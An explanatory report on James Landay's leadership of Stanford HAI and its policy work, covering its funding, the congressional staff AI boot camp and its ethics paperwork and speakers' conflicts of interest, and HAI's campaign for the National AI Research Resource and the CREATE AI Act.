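# James Landay and Stanford HAI's policy work in Washington and beyond

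## James Landay, Stanford HAI and who runs its policy work

James Landay is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and the director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which he and three colleagues founded in 2019. HAI funds AI research across the university, runs courses, and tries to inform AI policymakers in Washington, in California and abroad. It trains congressional staff, argues for public computing for academic researchers, publishes an annual data report called the AI Index, and advises governments. Landay has led HAI alone only since early 2026. Other people started most of its policy programmes before then, so judging the work requires knowing who held which job and when.

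### Landay's career and his idea of human-centered AI

Landay works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. For the doctorate he finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996, he built a program called SILK (Sketching Interfaces Like Krazy). A designer could draw a rough button or scroll bar on an electronic tablet and then operate the drawing as if it were a finished screen. Landay explains in Stanford HAI's profile *James Landay* (2024) that an informal sketch keeps people thinking about the big idea instead of the fonts and colours.

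Landay taught at Berkeley, then spent ten years at the University of Washington, where his lab designed UbiFit, a pager-sized exercise tracker that came before the Fitbit. The user's phone showed a garden that grew flowers as they met exercise goals. From 2003 to 2006 he also directed an Intel laboratory in Seattle. His team there put radio tags on household objects and trained a machine learning model to infer what an older person living at home was doing. For example, someone who picks up the toothbrush and toothpaste is probably brushing their teeth. Landay moved to Stanford in 2014. In 2024 he won a lifetime research award from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists.

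Very little of this is policy. His official biography, Stanford HAI's *James Landay*, lists nothing closer to government service than six years on an advisory committee for the computing arm of the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds academic research.

Landay's main contribution to HAI's outlook is the term "human-centered" in its name, which he borrowed from his own field and insisted on when the institute began. He then noticed that colleagues meant different things by it. At first he thought this was harmless, but he came to believe that HAI would work better with an agreed meaning. Under the definition he had reached by 2024, the designers of an AI system must consider its users, the communities it affects, and society at large from the start.

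Stanford HAI's profile uses health care as its example. A medical project is human-centered only if the researchers consider what it will do to doctors, patients and everyone else. For instance, a program might advise hospital doctors on which patients to treat first. The doctors are the users, and an ordinary design process would check that they find the program clear and quick. The patients are the community. They never use the program, but its advice affects how long they wait, so the designers need to learn what worries them. Once many hospitals adopt the program, it also affects society. If its advice is worse for people with thin medical records, a section of the population may get slower care, and no single doctor or patient could notice.

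Landay's standard for human-centered AI is demanding mainly about timing. If a sociologist studies an algorithm's effect on workers only after a company has started using it, Landay does not count that as human-centered AI. He also thinks good intentions are not enough, and he titled a lecture that Stanford HAI announced for February 2024 "'AI For Good' Isn't Good Enough".

The definition is incomplete as a test for policy because it covers whose interests a design team should weigh and when, but not what to do when those interests conflict, as they do in any hospital queue. Landay seems to regard this as unfinished work. In 2024 he said he was trying to create a design process that joins the three levels, and two years later he was still working out what the term means in practice, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026).

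### What HAI is and who pays for it

Landay's three co-founders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped create ImageNet, the image database that drove much of modern AI's early progress; John Etchemendy, a former provost of Stanford; and Christopher Manning, who works on computers and language. By May 2026 HAI had a network of more than 400 scholars and had given out $60 million in research grants since its founding. Many of these scholars hold their main posts elsewhere in the university, in medicine, law, business or the humanities. Several research centers are part of HAI or work closely with it. The computer scientist Percy Liang leads the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which tests large AI models. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson leads the Digital Economy Lab, which studies AI and jobs, and the law professor Daniel Ho directs RegLab, which works on regulation and government.

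Most of Stanford HAI's income comes from donations. In its annual report for the 2024–25 academic year, HAI reported income of $36.2 million. Gifts and other income made up 83.5% of this, endowment payouts 12.5%, and sponsored research, which normally means outside research grants, 4%. HAI spent $34.5 million: about $12.6 million on research, $10.5 million on operations, $7.9 million on community and programmes, and $3.5 million on faculty fellows and research scholars. The accounts have no separate line for policy, so an outsider cannot tell what the Washington work costs or which donors pay for it.

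Companies help fund HAI through an affiliate programme. That year, the programme funded more than 50 research projects and benefited more than 40 Stanford faculty members. HAI also taught 475 executives from over 70 companies and ran courses in Abu Dhabi and Singapore for clients of Accenture, a consulting firm and HAI affiliate. In The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), Landay said it was good for companies to "learn about our point of view, while they also help fund research at Stanford".

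None of this shows that companies steer what HAI tells governments. In the same interview, Landay called for more transparency about the data inside large AI systems and said that companies would probably resist it, partly because they fear legal liability. Still, HAI advises governments on an industry that helps fund it. Outsiders can't work out the industry's share of that funding because the accounts combine gifts and other income in one figure.

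### From vice-director to sole director

Landay's first post at HAI was vice-director, in charge of research. An older biography from Stanford Bio-X, another Stanford institute, lists him as vice-director. In early 2024, when he won his lifetime award, Stanford HAI said he "leads all research efforts at the institute".

He then stood in for Li. Stanford HAI's undated *Leadership* page lists Li as on leave and Landay as acting co-director alongside Etchemendy. By August 2024 HAI was calling Landay its newly appointed co-director, without "acting", and he still oversaw the research grants. Li came back, and she, Landay and Etchemendy signed the annual report for the 2024–25 academic year as co-directors.

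Stanford originally planned to have two directors. Stanford University's *Report of the president* (2026), an official list of appointments, lists Landay and the economist Guido Imbens as co-directors of a "merged Institute for AI and Data Science" for three years from 1 October 2025. Imbens, a Nobel laureate who ran the university's data science initiative at the time, returned to his teaching and research after only a few months as co-director.

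The exact date Landay became sole director is not on the public record. In dated items on his biography page, Stanford HAI calls him co-director on 23 January 2026 and director on 2 April. A second Stanford University list, of appointments the university reviewed between January and March, still gives Imbens's title as "Denning Co-Director" in an entry about one of his other posts, and has no entry for Landay's new job. The change most likely happened in the ten weeks between 23 January and 2 April. When HAI announced its new structure on 4 May, it described Landay as "continuing" in the role.

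### The merger with Stanford Data Science

Under that announcement, HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, which supported research and teaching with large datasets across the campus. The mathematician and statistician Emmanuel Candès launched the initiative, and Imbens took it over in April 2025, according to Stanford University's *Guido W. Imbens named director of Stanford Data Science* (2025). Stanford Data Science brought a fellowship programme for young researchers and a computing cluster called Marlowe, which Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford* describes as a $30 million supercomputer. The combined institute kept HAI's name.

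Landay gave his reasons in a Stanford HAI interview, *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026). He said research on health care, schools or the origins of the cosmos needs both AI and large, often sensitive datasets, and one institute can supply both. He also wanted the university to move faster. He said AI had changed life more quickly than the founders expected in 2019, and the time left to shape it for the public good had become "much, much shorter".

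Several people changed roles in the merger. Li gave up her co-directorship and became special adviser on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin. She remains founding director and a senior fellow at HAI, and she co-chairs its advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. Hennessy described the council's job as offering an outside perspective and helping to "identify and secure the resources" HAI needs, which in a university means raising money. Candès became an associate director in charge of computing, and Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and adviser. Li also has a commercial interest in the field, because she founded the AI start-up World Labs, as The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026) notes.

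Policy had a small part in this. The new HAI has three aims: discovery, education, and understanding and shaping AI's effects on society. Policy belongs under the third, but when the interviewer asked Landay what that aim meant in practice, he talked about research on jobs, how companies organise work, and design methods. He did not mention Congress or federal agencies. The announcement named no new head of policy, and the staff who ran that work before the merger appear to have carried on.

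### Who does the policy work

Members of Congress vote on laws, but they rely on office and committee staff to read the technical material, draft the bills and prepare questions for hearings. Once a law passes or the president issues an order, federal agencies write the detailed rules and run the programmes, often after publishing a request for comment that anyone may answer. A university can therefore contribute to policy through congressional staff and agency requests for comment, without personal ties to members of Congress.

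Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, is the senior administrator on the policy side. He signed the 2024–25 annual report with the three co-directors and often speaks for HAI on policy. HAI lists a Politico interview with him, from a few days after the merger, about AI competition between the United States and China. Elena Cryst was director of policy and society in the 2024–25 staff list. HAI also had five policy fellows that year, whose subjects included privacy, international policy and California.

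One of the five, Rohini Kosoglu, had been domestic policy adviser to the US vice president and a chief of staff in the Senate. When she joined in July 2023, she told Stanford HAI (2023) she would be a "conduit between the two coasts", passing HAI's positions to the federal government and the government's concerns back to Stanford's researchers. She also expected to help sort the "flood of requests" reaching the institute. So demand from Washington was already high before Landay became co-director, and HAI had to choose which requests to answer. While at HAI, Kosoglu was also a partner at a venture fund investing in young technology and health care companies.

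Professors supply most of the expertise. In 2024–25 HAI published nine policy briefs, two shorter issue briefs and two white papers, and answered four federal requests for comment. More than 70 Stanford faculty members and scholars took part. A typical brief adapts existing academic research for busy officials. One brief that year explained an AI system from Ho's lab that searches a body of law for outdated requirements. Ho then helped the city of San Francisco use the system.

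HAI also teaches policymakers, and its best-known course is the boot camp for congressional staff. In the same year, it trained 44 California state officials for a day and gave a free online course to 1,234 policymakers from 80 countries. Senior faculty also speak to official bodies in person. Li briefed the United Nations Security Council in December 2024. In September 2025, so did Yejin Choi, a computer scientist whom HAI had recruited that year.

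HAI comes closest to writing law through its students. In the summer of 2025, it placed eight of them in congressional offices and research organisations in Washington. One, Alberto Tono, drafted bills for Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Another, Clara Yi, looked for ways the Senate committee in charge of federal spending could use AI in its work.

Landay did not start most of these activities. The boot camp began in 2022, when his job at HAI was research. The AI Index had reached its eighth edition by 2025. The campaign for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme to give academics computing power and data, began under Li and Etchemendy. Li also led the AI report commissioned by California's governor, who received it in June 2025. As one of three co-directors, Landay shares responsibility for what HAI did from 2024 on, and his grants paid for some of the research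 behind it.

Most of the policy papers that carry Landay's name date from October 2025 or later. That month he, Li, Etchemendy and Manning argued in an essay that universities should take back AI research for the public good. In December 2025 he and seven others, including Wald, Ho, Li and Imbens, signed a reply to the White House science office on how to speed up American science. He and members of HAI's policy staff then published two papers, in February and July 2026, on AI sovereignty, meaning a government's control over the AI its country depends on.

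## Teaching congressional staff about AI

HAI's boot camp has brought two to three dozen congressional staff to Stanford for three days every August since 2022. It grew out of a computer security course. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, Herb Lin, who studies cybersecurity, and Russell Wald started that course in 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the programme booklet for the first AI course. Wald told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that someone on the Intelligence Committee had suggested a modest goal of raising the staff's knowledge from three to five on a ten-point scale.

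In 2019 Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre, ran a course on cybersecurity and AI. HAI's accounts differ on whether this was the start of its own programme. Stanford HAI (2023) dates the launch to 2019, but Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes the August 2022 event as Stanford's first congressional boot camp solely on AI. Etchemendy and Li hosted the 2022 course. Landay, then in charge of HAI's research, was not on the programme in 2022 or 2024, but he taught the opening class in 2026.

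### How staff get a place

HAI's boot camp is meant for mid-level and senior staff with permanent jobs in Congress. Fellows, who work there temporarily, cannot apply, and attendance is in person only, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026). HAI pays for the flight from Washington, the hotel, course meals and transport around the Bay Area. Each staffer who finishes gets a Stanford certificate.

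HAI looks for a mix of race, gender, party and chamber when choosing applicants, Wald told VentureBeat. He also wants people from members' personal offices, because AI now affects health care, labour and other subjects outside the technology committees' work. Hundreds of people applied for 28 places in 2023, 40% more than the year before, according to a Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku quoted in *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023).

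Wald refuses to hold the course in Washington, where he expects that "life is going to intervene" and staff will drop out. Staff who fly in are more committed, but the class is smaller. Johns Hopkins University planned to teach about 50 staff in Washington on a single day in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Princeton held similar sessions that spring.

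### Ethics approval and disclosure

House staff also need the House Committee on Ethics to approve a trip in advance if a private organisation is paying for their travel. One House staffer's papers, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024), show the steps. Senate staff follow a separate procedure.

Wald signed Stanford's sponsor form on 26 June 2024. On the form, sponsors must state who is paying, why they invited each person, and each guest's flight class, hotel and hourly schedule. They must also declare that no registered lobbyist or foreign agent is helping to pay. Stanford explained every House invitation by saying that the person had "jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence".

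The sponsor gives this form to the staffer, who sends it to the committee with a second form. Under the instructions, the staffer should submit both at least 30 days before departure. In its acceptance letter, dated 5 July, HAI told the staffer to file by 8 July, 28 days before the flight. The committee approved the trip on 29 July, a week before it began.

A university can run a three-day course for congressional staff whether or not it employs lobbyists, while an ordinary organisation that employs one can pay only for a one-day event, with at most two nights' lodging. HAI still told staff it could not pay for their taxis to the airport in Washington, because the 72-hour limit would then start with the ride, and the programme already filled all 72 hours.

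The staffer travelled from 5 to 8 August. Stanford paid $515.99 for an economy ticket, $117.90 for ground transport, $735 for three hotel nights and $249 for meals. The total was $1,617.89, below the $2,194 Stanford had estimated in June. One traveller's costs the year before were $1,850.61, according to another filing with the U.S. House of Representatives (2023). At the 2024 price, travel for a class of 27 would cost about $44,000, not counting HAI's staff time or classrooms.

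After the trip, the sponsor has 10 days to give the traveller a record of the actual costs. The traveller has 15 days to file all the paperwork with the Clerk of the House, and must confirm that they took part in every activity on the agenda or explain why they didn't. The member of Congress who employs the traveller also signs, certifying that the trip served official duties and would not look like using public office for private gain (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

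This paperwork makes the boot camp easier to check than a private meeting with a lobbyist. Its main gap is that it covers the sponsor's interest in the subject but not the speakers' interests.

The costs are also modest compared with those of some other AI policy trips. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes how IFC, a group founded by a Democratic fundraising firm, put staff up in a five-star London hotel. *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs* (Shaw, 2026) reports that another group, Center Forward, took staff to company headquarters as the House left for its August 2026 recess, and that some of those companies helped fund the group.

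### Who has attended

The travel papers are also the best source on attendance. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, counted participants from the lists attached to the papers. The 2026 figure below comes from the staff biographies in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a booklet HAI prepared before the event, so the count may include people who dropped out.

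| Year | Total | Democratic | Republican | HAI's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 25 |
| 2023 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 28 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 | – |
| 2026 | 24 | 11 | 10 | – |

The party columns do not always add up to the total because the source gives no party for some committee staff. In 2026 there were three such people, two from the appropriations committees, which control federal spending, and one from the House committee on competition with China. That year 14 people came from the House and ten from the Senate.

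Dropouts may explain why LegiStorm and HAI disagree about 2023. In 2024, Stanford's list of House participants had 18 names in early July and 16 in the final version after the course, so a count from an early list would be too high. HAI's own figures are also slightly inconsistent. In 2023 HAI reported 76 participants since 2019. Subtracting 24 for 2019 and 28 for 2023 leaves 24 for 2022, which matches LegiStorm's count but not the 25 HAI announced at the time.

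The classes are balanced between the parties, and some participants are senior. The 2024 class included advisers to the Republican Speaker of the House and to the leader of the House Democrats. One 2026 participant was working for Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on bills for a national AI framework, including the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws. Others in that class handled health, energy or defence.

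### The three days

In 2024 the staff landed in San Francisco just before 10 a.m. and were in class soon after 11. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and HAI fellow, began with the basics, including neural networks and gradient descent, the step-by-step method most AI models use to learn from their errors. The rest of the first day covered safety, data, chips and large AI models. The second day covered AI's uses in schools, hospitals, workplaces and government, and ended with a panel of business people and a dinner discussion on democracy.

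The third day included a three-hour simulation of a National Security Council meeting, in which staff had to respond to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and consider whether to deploy AI. Staff don't build models on the course. Wald told VentureBeat that hands-on coding would be counterproductive, because staff mainly need to know what the technology can do and how it affects society.

Most sessions in 2024 followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. HAI allowed journalists only at the business panel and the main dinner.

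HAI changed the programme for 2026. It dropped Norvig's introduction, the class on how large models work, the session on deepfakes and the Taiwan exercise. It added classes on robotics, scientific discovery, updating old laws, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. A session on AI and climate change became one on finding enough energy for AI. The main dinner discussion in 2024 was about AI's effect on democracy, and in 2026 it was "The New American Industrial Era".

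Risk and governance took up a small part of both programmes. In 2024 HAI gave an hour each to safe and robust AI and the governance of large models, out of about 18 hours of daytime sessions. In 2026 it kept both hours and added the hour on updating the law, out of about 17. If the 2024 deepfakes session counts as risk, HAI spent the same amount of time on risk and governance in both years.

The hour on safety covered a narrow range of risks. HAI's description mentions driverless cars, autonomous aircraft, biased data and systems that are hard to explain. A Republican senator's policy counsel wrote in his 2026 biography that he was especially interested in AI alignment and control, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and how to contain them if they don't. No session was devoted to these topics, although the one on agents was due to cover the dangers of delegating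 control.

In 2026, Landay was the only speaker in the opening hour, "A Call for Human-Centered AI", which replaced Norvig's introduction. According to Stanford HAI's description, he planned to make his usual case for human-centered AI and urge developers to involve social scientists, doctors, lawyers and members of the affected community early on. That is useful for staff to hear, but it meant their class began with one professor's case for how companies should build AI, while the 2024 class had begun with an explanation of how AI works.

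### Is the course independent?

Wald told VentureBeat that HAI is trying to give staff the tools to think critically, not tell them what to do. But its teachers do make recommendations. At the 2022 course, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at HAI, suggested society-wide limits on collecting data and a tax on data as an asset. Daniel Schwartz, the dean of Stanford's education school, called for federal action on universal broadband. Technology companies would hardly have welcomed King's ideas, so the fact that she suggested them at the course is some evidence that the companies do not control the teaching.

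HAI also has interests of its own. In the 2026 booklet, Landay, Li and Wald told the staff that American leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". They may well be right, but Stanford would benefit from that investment, and two people in the class worked for the committees that decide whether to fund it.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation seems to have been the main funder of the 2023 course, and Wald reportedly said that his division takes no corporate money. Both claims come from Best of AI, a site that posts machine-written news summaries. Its source was probably Tiku's August 2023 report in The Washington Post, which the summary closely matches. The foundation's president, Vilas Dhar, had spoken on the business panel at the 2022 course.

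The 2024 House papers list Stanford as the only payer. The sponsor form requires a university to list any outside donor whose money was meant for the trip, so a McGovern grant for that year's travel should have appeared there. The foundation may have paid only in 2023, or supported HAI's policy work in general.

Wald's statement covers only his division, and the institute as a whole does take money from companies. Companies also supply speakers. Google's James Manyika spoke in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and executives from Meta and Anthropic closed the 2023 course with a session on industry's role in AI policy. The 2024 business panel included a Salesforce executive responsible for ethics and the founder of Credo AI, which sells tools for governing AI. It also included Michael Kratsios of Scale AI, who became President Trump's science adviser the following year.

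In 2026 HAI invited Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, to the main dinner with Li and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, and Congress has been debating which chips the company may sell to China. The business panel that day included an investor, a Google DeepMind adviser and Matt Perault, who runs AI policy for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but no one comparable to the ethics and governance executives of 2024. HAI did schedule critics of the industry elsewhere, including Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable.

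Several of the hosts and teachers hold outside posts in the industry:

- John Hennessy, who was due to speak on the last evening, chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.
- Li is chief executive of her start-up, World Labs.
- Philip Wong, one of the teachers in the class on chips, advises the chipmaker TSMC as its chief scientist.
- Rice sits on the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software.

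HAI printed all of these roles in the booklet, so an attentive staffer could take them into account. But the conflict remains, and staff still have to work out for themselves when a speaker's advice would help the speaker's company.

The Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, has criticised this kind of overlap, though not the boot camp itself. In May 2024 it examined a roundtable that Representative Ro Khanna had convened on Capitol Hill. *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars* found that 15 of the 22 academics had ties to large technology companies. Four of the 15 were on the boot camp's programme in 2026: Li, Erik Brynjolfsson, Rob Reich and Raji.

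The group describes HAI as backed by Google and Microsoft, but gives no amounts or dates. HAI's own accounts confirm that companies help fund it, but don't show how much each one gives. The group's definition of a tie is very broad. It counts Raji because she worked with Google's ethics team and held a fellowship at a nonprofit that technology companies had founded. The group also says that some of the 15 have criticised the industry. The finding is a good argument for disclosure, but it is weak evidence that any of these people say what companies want.

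Reich replied by citing HAI's fundraising policy, which rules out gifts that "might compromise the independence, accuracy, or autonomy of our work". The policy is sensible, but it covers only conditions attached to donations. A speaker's shares, board seat or job can create a conflict even if HAI takes no money from the company.

### What staff do with it afterwards

No one appears to have published measurements of what staff learn at the boot camp or do differently afterwards. HAI instead cites testimonials and the later careers of people who attended. In 2023 a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee told Stanford HAI that she had left with "a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks". Wald said that one person from the 2019 class had joined President Biden's cabinet, and that others had taken senior posts at the federal standards agency and the White House science office.

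We can learn little about the teaching from those careers, because HAI picks experienced staff who already want to work on technology, and many of them would have risen anyway. The cabinet member, presumably the trade representative Katherine Tai, took the mixed course on cybersecurity and AI three years before the current course began.

HAI could find out more at little cost. It could give staff a short test on the first morning and again six months later. Because it turns away most applicants, it could also ask attendees and rejected applicants the same questions a year later to see whether attendees had drafted more AI bills or called different witnesses to hearings. The two groups would differ from the start because HAI chooses whom to admit, so for a fair comparison it would have to fill at least some places by lottery.

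## Making the case for public computing and university research

When Landay, Li and Wald asked the 2026 boot camp class for research funding, they drew on an argument HAI has made since 2019. Building and studying the most powerful AI systems takes more chips and computing time than any university can afford. Companies can afford them, but they publish less of what they learn than they used to. As a result, the public knows less about AI, and students can practise on the largest systems only by joining a company. HAI concludes that the government should pay for computing that academics can share.

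The campaign's main goal was the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program to provide public computing for research, which started as a pilot in January 2024. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a center to run it for the long term, although Congress had not yet written the program into law.

### How strong is the argument?

HAI published its fullest comparison of university and company computing in December 2024. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had over 1,000 times more compute than universities. The week Princeton announced it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips, then the best available, Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Academics with any access to such chips typically had one to eight, while an industry researcher might have thousands.

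Comparing purchases overstates the research gap, because companies also need chips to run products for customers. The comparison between individual researchers is fairer and still shows a very large gap.

More recent figures for public computing suggest the problem remains. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a January 2026 guide for applicants by Dahan, Michael and colleagues, lists 1,360 H100-generation chips at five federally supported computing centres, plus more than 2,000 older ones. Researchers in another federal programme share some of these machines. The newer chips amount to about 1.4% of the 100,000 H100s that the start-up xAI was already using to train a model in 2024.

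*Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good*, an October 2025 Stanford HAI essay by Landay, Li, Etchemendy and Manning, provides the evidence that companies publish less. They wrote that Google DeepMind had stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and now held some papers back for six months. They also wrote that Meta was making deep cuts to its main research laboratory and that OpenAI increasingly preferred blog posts to peer-reviewed papers.

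These are good examples, but the four authors did not count papers, so they can't show how far publishing has fallen overall. Their history also gives companies some of the credit for open science, since two of the open tools they praise, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook.

The essay cites reports that Meta offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more as a sign that universities can't supply enough people who know how to build large models. Klyman and colleagues add that new AI PhDs were equally likely to enter academia or industry in 2011, but nearly 70% chose industry by 2020. More compute would help universities teach students to build large models, but it would do less to keep graduates in academia, since Klyman and colleagues put average pay at $113,000 for a computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at companies such as Meta.

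### From a research cloud to the NAIRR

In their original plan, Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), Li and Etchemendy asked for a task force to design a "National Research Cloud" that would offer academics cheap computing, expert help and secure access to government data, such as Medicare records. Google had just spent nearly $1.5 million on computing to train a single chatbot, more than an academic project could pay.

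HAI had already persuaded the leaders of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the president and Congress, but held it back when the pandemic began. The universities had sent it by the end of June, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Technology companies supported the research cloud too, and The Washington Times (2020) reported that IBM and Microsoft had also joined the push.

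Congress ordered the task force in a law that took effect in January 2021. It had 12 technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They included Li and Andrew Moore, who ran Google's cloud AI business. The group held 11 meetings and dissolved in April 2023, after recommending that the government build the NAIRR in phases, according to NSF.

To give the task force a head start, HAI and Stanford Law School ran a course in which students and faculty spent nearly ten months studying how to build the resource. They published the results as *Building a National AI Research Resource* in October 2021, about four months after the task force began. Li could present the report's ideas to the task force directly, but she was only one of its dozen members.

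President Biden then called for a pilot in his 2023 executive order on AI, and NSF launched it in January 2024. President Trump later revoked the order, but the pilot continued. NSF now presents the programme as part of Trump's AI Action Plan.

HAI deserves credit for an early proposal, for organising the universities and for the 2021 blueprint. HAI says Li and Etchemendy were "among the first" to call for the NAIRR, while VentureBeat says they proposed it first. Members of Congress created the task force, NSF built the pilot, and other agencies and companies supplied much of what it offers. Landay did not sign the 2020 proposal or sit on the task force.

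### How a researcher gets computing time

An NAIRR award is computing time or another service, not cash. According to Dahan and colleagues' guide, the process in early 2026 worked like this:

1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages. It explains the project, calculates how much computing it needs and shows that the team is ready to start.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
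3. A committee with members from every provider matches successful projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay invisible to the companies.
4. The researcher hears back within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks.
5. The team has 12 months to use the award and must make its results openly available.

A researcher who needs to test a method first can request a smaller award, lasting up to three months, and get an answer within two weeks.

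Teachers can apply too. The guide gives the example of a class of 150 students who need online programming notebooks for six hours a week over 18 weeks. For the final project, each student also needs ten hours a week on a powerful chip for two weeks, or 3,000 chip-hours in total (150 × 10 × 2). At 32 credits an hour on the chosen system, the teacher asks for 96,000 credits.

At most universities, 3,000 chip-hours would make a real difference to a course, but a cluster of 100,000 chips uses that many in under two minutes.

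### Money and legal status in late 2026

By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a total of about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. These figures show wide use but don't measure how much good research resulted.

The NAIRR has no simple budget figure, because agencies and companies contribute machines, software and staff time as well as money. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the new operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for coordination, a website, training and user support, but not a new national supercomputer. A Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot in the 2026 budget, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate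 Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

NSF's own budget is also at risk. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for 2026, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for 2027, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Trump administration asked for just under $4 billion, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The request included $655 million for AI, which would fare better than much of the agency's other work.

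Government Executive (2026) described the NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's AI infrastructure, while MeriTalk described it as lacking permanent status. Both descriptions are fair, since NSF has decided to keep the programme but no law requires it to, and a later director could close it.

The CREATE AI Act would change that. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker introduced the current Senate version in April 2026. U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would give NSF a year to establish the NAIRR and require it to report on the NAIRR annually after that. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofits could use it, as could government bodies and small companies with federal funding. NSF could charge fees but would have to offer some free access.

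The 2026 Senate bill would secure the programme's legal status but not its size, because it specifies no sum of money and Congress would still have to fund the programme separately. In 2024 Klyman and colleagues said that bills like the CREATE AI Act would be a "once-in-a-generation investment", which is a poor description of the 2026 text.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the House version of the CREATE AI Act in March 2025, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. The committee had approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but that one never became law. As of early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action after the June vote.

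A second route is the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would also establish the NAIRR in law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, but it would block some state AI laws for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats were likely to oppose it and that Republican leaders were sceptical. The NAIRR has a better chance in its own bill, which has support from both parties and isn't tied to that dispute. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse.

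HAI's influence on these recent bills is hard to establish. The House Science Committee's page, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists three endorsers: an engineers' association, the nonprofit SeedAI and a technology trade group. HAI is not among them, though it has publicly supported the bill. One of Obernolte's staff attended the August 2026 boot camp, but that was after the committee vote and the release of the broader draft.

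### Landay's own proposals

Landay's contribution is mainly about what universities should do with more computing if they get it. In the October 2025 essay, he and his co-authors called for research centres on several continents that would share data, computing, models and professional staff. They did not estimate the cost or explain who would decide what the centres worked on.

The NAIRR couldn't supply such a network on its own, because its users must be based in the United States. A professor in Nairobi could reuse the open results of an NAIRR project but couldn't use the NAIRR's computers. Landay's plan would therefore need agreements between governments or universities, or a separate source of money.

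He made a more conventional case to the Trump administration that December, in a reply he signed to the White House science office. The reply, Stanford HAI's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), presented universities as the home of long-term research driven by curiosity. It also acknowledged that its authors' institutes work with industry and often receive federal support, so officials could see that the authors had a stake in the answer.

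By May 2026, when HAI announced its merger with Stanford Data Science, Landay was focusing more on how universities organise research. He told Stanford HAI that he wanted "team science at scale", with groups of 20 to 30 people instead of the usual laboratory of about five. Professors and students would work alongside professional engineers, data scientists, designers and programme managers. A medical AI project, for instance, could have engineers to maintain its software after the student who wrote it graduates.

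Team science was already part of HAI's policy work. Klyman and colleagues, who included Li and Wald but not Landay, had recommended it in 2024, citing large physics laboratories and Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins. They also identified an obstacle that money alone won't remove. Universities promote people largely for individual achievement, so they would need new ways to credit shared work.

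Cost is the other obstacle. In November 2026 HAI awarded $3.5 million to seven research teams, an average of $500,000 each. The average grant would pay one research scientist for about a year and a half at the Meta salary in the 2024 comparison. Universities can hire for less, but a team of 25 would still cost far more than one of these grants.

### Objections to the plan

AI Now and Data & Society, two institutes that study technology's effects on society, objected in 2021 that a NAIRR built on commercial clouds would subsidise large technology companies. They had reason to worry, because cloud companies had backed the idea from the start and a Google executive helped to design it. The CREATE AI Act would also let NSF buy computing from such companies.

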